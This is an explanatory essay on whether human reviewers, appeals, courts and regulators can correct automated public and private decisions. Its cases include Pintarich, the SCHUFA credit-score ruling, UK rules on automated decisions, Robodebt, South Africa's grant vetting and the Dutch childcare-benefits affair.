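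The assistant was right on about 88% of the 192 questions for which three physicians rated the sources, so physicians using it would probably have scored higher if they had accepted every answer. Similarly, in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarized in *AI Consilium* (2026), AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians working with the AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone. An earlier trial found no significant benefit from giving physicians GPT-4, even though GPT-4 did well by itself.

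Most of these trials used written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. Written cases probably understate what doctors contribute, because they give the doctor and the model the same information. In a clinic, a doctor can notice that a patient is short of breath or hiding something, while the model receives only what someone types in.

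### Green's case against human oversight

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to check the output. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents of this kind. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasized human discretion and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) still described human review as the default safeguard in American policy.

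Green argues that most research shows people can't reliably correct algorithms. They follow bad advice, reject good advice, and do not improve much when they are given explanations of the advice. Requiring human oversight then does harm, because it makes officials comfortable using tools they would otherwise have rejected. For example, in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green replies that a score that never changes a sentence is useless. If it does change sentences, the judge's discretion doesn't remove the court's doubts about its accuracy.

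Oversight rules also move blame to staff. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have investigated properly, but the chief and the vendors had more control over whether officers used such a system.

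The main reply to Green is that overriding lets staff use information the model lacks. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives two situations in which this matters: errors in the data and unusual cases. Green answers that if an algorithm leaves out something essential, the agency should add it or stop using the algorithm. But the Colorado agency could not add the text of new allegations, because nobody uploaded it to the state's servers. If the agency had stopped using the score, it would have lost a tool that seems to have prevented injuries.

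This trial is a good counterexample to the claim that oversight generally fails, but it fits Green's proposal. Green would let an agency use an algorithm with human oversight if it first published evidence that the combination works and the public had a chance to review and approve the plan. Few agencies have evidence as good as Colorado's. Green's point about blame still applies even where overrides work, since staff can be blamed for a tool they did not choose.

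### Where discretion goes

Managers may want staff to carry this responsibility. For *Disengagement through Algorithms*, Poiroux (2024) interviewed 40 managers, engineers and expert users in six European projects. The interviews suggest that people start such projects to stop telling others what to decide, rather than to replace them. The users then have to choose, and the organization evaluates the algorithm largely by whether they find it useful and understandable. This gives expert users more freedom than the oversight Green criticizes. But users can be satisfied with a tool that has a poor target variable, and the managers who could change the target have withdrawn from the decisions.

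Managers who try to remove discretion may not succeed either. Max Weber described an ideal bureaucracy in which officials apply rules almost mechanically, while Michael Lipsky argued that police officers, teachers and social workers make policy by how they apply rules. Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, prefer a theory by the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a French state monopoly with strict rules for nearly everything. No rule could determine when machines would break down, and only the maintenance workers could fix them, so those workers had a great deal of power over when and how repairs happened.

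Pääkkönen and colleagues argue that discretion is likewise concentrated wherever an algorithm leaves something uncertain. Australia's aged-care assessors are not allowed to override a funding level, so they exercise their discretion when completing the questionnaire.

### When overrides work, and when they change the objective

To correct an algorithm, staff need information from an independent source, such as a phone call or the original records. The bail study shows that this is not enough, because most judges had extra information but used it badly. Staff also need to know which facts matter, and feedback on their past decisions would probably help them learn.

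To correct an algorithm, staff need time to check its decisions. In Aghion and Tirole's model, managers accept more proposals unchecked when they have more subordinates or tighter deadlines. In Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green similarly says that people who review automated decisions "have many cases to review" on a tight schedule.

Overriding the algorithm must not be too risky or difficult for staff. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommendations for leniency made bail judges 30–40% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. One explanation is that judges who follow the recommendation are blamed less if the defendant commits a crime. This would also discourage judges from overriding recommendations, as naviHealth's length-of-stay target could discourage case managers from recommending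 more days. Requiring a supervisor's approval is a weaker deterrent, and Allegheny's workers still declined to investigate about a third of "mandatory" reports. But if supervisors reverse most overrides, staff have little reason to look for mistakes.

Finally, staff should record their reasons. None of these studies tested whether this improves individual decisions, but without records an organization can't learn much from its overrides. Good overrides can also hide a fault in the software. In Allegheny County, workers investigated the highest-risk children at about the same rate however low the displayed score was. A manager who checked only whether those children got a visit would have seen nothing wrong.

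Counting overrides by type of case can reveal such a fault. Suppose the invented benefits office produces 1,000 draft refusals a month, 100 of them for people with irregular earnings. Caseworkers override 40 of those 100 and 18 of the other 900. The override rate is 40% for people with irregular earnings and 2% for everyone else, a difference hidden by the unremarkable overall rate of 5.8%.

The gap may mean that the formula is wrong, but the caseworkers could also be too generous to people with irregular earnings. To find out, the office would have to check who qualified in a random sample of both overridden and accepted refusals. If the caseworkers were right, someone with authority over the formula has to see the results and order a change. Otherwise the caseworkers will have another 100 draft refusals to check next month, and people whose wrongful refusals they miss will still go without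 the benefit.

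## Whether appeals, courts and regulators can correct the objective

When a caseworker misses a wrongful refusal, the claimant can still appeal, complain to a regulator or go to court. Most of these routes require a decision to challenge. If software wrote the refusal letter, lawyers may disagree about whether anyone made a decision and, if so, who.

### What counts as a decision

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million in November 2014, of which about A$335,000 was interest. He asked the office to cancel the interest. An officer discussed the debt with him and keyed some details into a template. A computer used the template to produce a letter, which the officer never read. In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The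 tax office later told him it had sent the letter in error, and in 2016 it cancelled only part of the interest.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three appeal judges in the Federal Court of Australia agreed with Pintarich's reading of the tax office's letter, but he lost by two to one. The majority held that a decision to cancel interest requires both reaching a conclusion mentally and expressing it outwardly. The tax officer had not reached a conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much.

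Justice Kerr dissented, pointing out that Australian departments already relied on computers to make decisions in bulk. "The legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static," Kerr wrote. Kerr argued that if the officer had dictated a letter and signed it without noticing a typing error, it would still have been a decision. The majority thought cases like this one would be rare, which Kerr doubted. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

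The ruling concerns one power in tax law, and both sides had accepted that using it required a decision. Its reasoning is still hard to apply to fully automated systems, where nobody reaches a conclusion about any particular person. Some Australian statutes solve this by treating a computer's output as the agency's decision. Without such a provision, an agency could argue that it is not bound by its own letter, or that the recipient has nothing to challenge. Kerr's approach is fairer to people who have to rely on official letters.

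The EU's highest court, the CJEU, took nearly the opposite approach in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused the applicant, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions. That argument would have put its scores outside the European restrictions on solely automated decisions that Uber's drivers relied on in Amsterdam.

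The CJEU held that the score was itself a decision if lenders "draw strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low. The CJEU also noted that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

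Under the majority's test in *Pintarich*, a judge checks whether a person made up their mind, while under the CJEU's test, a judge looks at what usually happens to people with a low score. If the invented benefits office were in the EU and its caseworkers accepted 97 of every 100 draft refusals, the formula's score would probably count as a decision, even though a caseworker sends each letter.

The CJEU's test also places legal duties on the company that sets the weights, but it doesn't require the company to change them. Nor did the test settle OQ's case. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to establish whether the score had determined the refusal, whether an exception allowed the scoring, and whether SCHUFA had met the conditions for it.

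### Britain's rules for solely automated decisions

Britain kept the EU's restrictions after leaving the union but has since loosened them. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, in force since 5 February 2026, an organization can generally let software alone make a significant decision about someone, such as whether to give them a loan. It must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and have a human intervene if they ask. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

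Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), described this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026). The Public Law Project, a legal charity, had objected in evidence to Parliament that the bill would remove people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them. The new rules put more of the work on the person affected, who has to notice a bad decision and contest it.

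The safeguards apply only if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision, and ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), says that a trained person with the authority to change the outcome should consider the relevant facts in every case. Occasional spot checks, designing the system and entering the data are not enough. By this standard, decisions on Australia's aged-care funding levels would probably count as solely automated, since neither the assessor nor the official who signs can change the level.

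The draft also excludes systems that only apply a simple rule people have already set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. An agency might argue that Robodebt's averaging was a rule of this kind, because officials had fixed the arithmetic in advance. The regulator could reply that the system was evaluating each person's income. The final guidance should settle whether the exclusion covers systems like Robodebt, since a simple rule can do as much harm as a complicated model.

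Employers can easily misjudge whether their software makes decisions or only supports them. Most of the employers the ICO spoke to for *Meaningful human involvement* thought their recruitment software only supported decisions. In one case study, a hiring manager had been trained to review every applicant, but studied those the software marked green and only glanced at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO concluded that the software alone had decided the red cases. A person could therefore choose one applicant while software rejected another for the same job. An employer that thinks a person made both decisions has no reason to tell the rejected applicant about the safeguards for automated decisions.

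Enforcement has been uncertain. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported in June that critics were threatening legal action, alleging that the ICO had ignored thousands of complaints. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In mid-November the Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. That guidance is supposed to inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

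*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, warns that companies that develop AI systems can pass liability on to the organizations that use them, which often have fewer resources and are less able to spot risks. A complaint may then reach an organization that cannot change the model.

### When an official signs the recommendation

Britain's new safeguards do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision, however much the software influenced the result. The EU's Platform Work Directive covers decisions that software merely supports, but only for platform workers. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) proposes filling the gap in Britain's safeguards with a duty that English courts have applied to public authorities since the 1970s.

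The duty comes from a dispute about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils within a few months. The education secretary thought this was unworkable because teachers were threatening not to help, and ordered the council to follow the previous council's plan. The judges ruled against him. Lord Diplock considered whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers.

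Huq argues that an authority relying heavily on an AI recommendation should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. For the American hospital that used a health-risk score, an obvious first question would have been what the score predicted. An official who learned that it predicted cost would have had reason to doubt every selection. A court that found an authority had never asked such a question could cast doubt on every decision made with the tool, much more than a second look at one file would.

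The duty is weak, though, because authorities decide for themselves how far to inquire, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig suggests closer review where AI threatens important interests. Huq thinks the existing standard is flexible enough, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more central information about that system becomes. Huq may be right in principle, but claimants would have to show how much an official relied on a system that the claimants may not know about, so Craig's approach would give them a better chance.

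### New frameworks, and a ruling in South Africa

Australia's Robodebt royal commission recommended a general framework for automated decisions. The government has accepted that it needs one and consulted on it in late 2024. The Attorney-General is to lead the work, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Such a framework could resolve the problem in *Pintarich* by stating when a computer's output counts as an agency's decision. From 10 December 2026, a narrower change will require organizations covered by the Privacy Act to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with software.

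The EU's AI Act relies heavily on human oversight. Developers of high-risk systems, which include many used for welfare, credit and hiring, must design them so that a person can override them and understand their limits. Organizations that use the systems must assign oversight to trained people with enough authority. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

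In South Africa, campaigners challenged the rules themselves. In May 2020 the government introduced a monthly grant, now worth R370 (about US$23), for people with no income. Regulations of April 2022 made applications online-only and often treated the result of automated bank and database checks as final. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) describes how the system could count any bank deposit as income, including a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. Applicants could appeal only online.

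The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, went to court in July 2023. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations invalid, including those that authorized the automated checks, but it did not hold that automation is always unlawful. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in late August 2026. In South Africa an appeal normally suspends a High Court order, so a successful challenge may not help applicants for years.

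### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

Unlike the organizations in South Africa, Dutch parents went years without finding a court willing to reject the rules. The Dutch tax administration pays parents an advance towards childcare, and the parents pay the rest. If a parent could not prove they had paid their whole share, the administration treated them as entitled to nothing and demanded the whole year's benefit back.

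Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year, the benefit covers €8,000 and a mother can prove that she paid €1,500 of her €2,000 share. Under the administration's rule, she owes €8,000. If the benefit instead covers 80% of the costs she can prove, she is entitled to

$$0.8 \times (8{,}000 + 1{,}500) = 7{,}600$$

and owes only €400. A missing receipt for €500 therefore costs her an extra €7,600.

From 2013, the administration also used a risk model to choose applications for staff to check. The model was trained on earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that staff were not told why an application received a high score. The Dutch data-protection authority found the use of nationality discriminatory and fined the administration €2.75 million that year for this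 and related violations.

The model and the repayment rule did different kinds of harm. Removing nationality from the model would have changed which parents came under suspicion, but those with a missing receipt would still have had to repay their full benefit. Many families also came under suspicion without the model. In 2014, for example, investigators who suspected fraud at a childcare agency in Eindhoven stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used the agency.

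Parents appealed, but the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, repeatedly upheld the rule because it read the legislation as leaving the administration no choice. Lower courts generally followed, so each defeat made the next parent's case harder. The appeals failed to correct the objective and gave officials a judicial endorsement of it.

Officials had identified the problem before the court changed its position. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax administration, warned in an internal memo that the administration had wronged the Eindhoven families and should compensate them. The National Ombudsman also recommended compensation that August but could not order it.

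On 23 October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position. It held that the administration could pay benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had proved, and could consider whether full recovery was disproportionate. The legislation had not changed, which suggests the court could have read it this way earlier. The court's administrative-law division apologized in 2021 for keeping to the strict reading too long.

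A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice" and criticized the judges as well as ministers and officials. The cabinet resigned over the affair the next month. The government promised €30,000 to each parent it recognized as a victim, with more for those who could show greater losses. Nearly 70,000 people had applied by the deadline, and by 2025 the government had recognized more than 40,000. Many were still waiting for a decision on their additional losses more than five years after the court corrected the rule.

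### When nobody seems responsible

A responsibility gap arises when nobody can fairly take the full blame for a harm. List's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a similar gap, because their makers and operators cannot predict what they will do. List doubts that unpredictability alone excuses anyone, but expects some harms even when everyone involved has been careful.

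List therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it meets one of two conditions. Either the system can make and act on moral judgments, so that it can bear responsibility itself, or some person or company has accepted liability for the harm it causes. The second condition resembles strict liability, under which a food company may have to pay for an illness even if it took care to prevent it.

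*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply, rejects both conditions. Nobody knows how to build a moral machine, and banning other kinds could deny patients a diagnostic tool that makes fewer mistakes than their doctors. Strict liability would make someone pay in full for a harm that List himself assumes was not fully their fault. An insurance scheme could compensate patients without blaming anyone.

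The reply is persuasive about compensation, but less so about prevention. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to check what its model predicts before selling it. An insurance scheme gives it that reason only if premiums depend on its record. Neither arrangement would have helped much with the patients whom the health-risk score missed, because they could not have known that a score based on a different label would have selected them.

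That case, like Robodebt, also suggests that genuine gaps are less common than they look. People chose cost as the label and averaging as the rule, and they could have chosen differently. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), which draws on Stafford Beer's work, Dan Davies describes how organizations can make such people hard to reach. He uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that hands a decision to a rule or procedure, so that nobody can be blamed for the result and complaints cannot affect it. For example, an airline passenger who loses a seat can complain to the gate agent, but the agent has no power over the policy, and the manager who wrote it never hears the complaint.

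OQ's loan refusal is an example of an accountability sink, since the bank could blame the score and SCHUFA could blame the bank. The CJEU partly fixed this by making the company that calculates the score answer for it. Some accountability sinks are useful, because a clerk who cannot bend a rule is harder to bribe or bully. But someone who can change the rule still has to find out how it affects people.

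### What each remedy reaches

The table compares six attempts to correct decisions or the rules behind them.

| Case | Who started it | What the ruling reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pintarich's tax letter | The taxpayer | Nothing, because he lost | 3 years 5 months from letter to appeal ruling |
| Robodebt tribunal ruling of March 2017 | A benefit recipient | One debt | Averaging continued for another 32 months |
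| US humanities grants | Grant holders and scholarly associations | More than 1,400 terminations | 13 months from termination to ruling |
| SCHUFA | A loan applicant, through a regulator | The legal status of credit scores on which lenders rely heavily | 5 years 2 months from complaint to CJEU ruling |
| South African grant | A think tank and a campaign group | The regulations on vetting | 18 months to the first ruling, then an appeal |
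| Dutch childcare benefit | Parents | The all-or-nothing repayment rule | About 5 years after the Eindhoven families lost their benefits |

Among the six cases, the two quickest rulings came where organizations challenged a rule or many decisions at once. These organizations had lawyers and could collect evidence from many people, while someone disputing a single debt has little reason to investigate the whole system. Six cases are too few to show which remedy is usually fastest, and their times are measured from different starting points.

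Individual appeals can also be too cheap for an agency to bother changing its rule. Suppose the invented benefits office wrongly refuses 1,000 people a year, each of whom should have received £3,000. If 5% of them appeal and all of these win, the office pays

$$0.05 \times 1{,}000 \times 3{,}000 = £150{,}000$$

and keeps £2.85 million that it owes to the others. Correcting the formula would cost it the full £3 million. An office that cares mostly about its budget will pay the 50 winners and leave the formula alone, much as Human Services did with averaging.

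More people may appeal now that language models can help them write a case. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that these models have already greatly increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. If the appeal rate in the example doubled, the office would still keep £2.7 million, and claimants would probably wait longer for a hearing.

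Regulators and ombudsmen can look beyond one person's case without waiting for a lawsuit. A regulator may be able to fine an organization or order it to stop, as the Dutch data-protection authority can, while an ombudsman usually has to persuade it to change. Both depend on what the organization tells them. For example, Australia's Ombudsman cleared Robodebt in 2017 after officials misled the investigation.

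A modest reform would connect individual appeals to the rule they challenge. After an agency had lost, say, ten appeals on the same ground, the tribunal could require it either to appeal to a higher court or to stop applying the rule to everyone else. Human Services avoided doing either for more than two years. The reform would not have helped Dutch parents before 2019, because they were losing their appeals.
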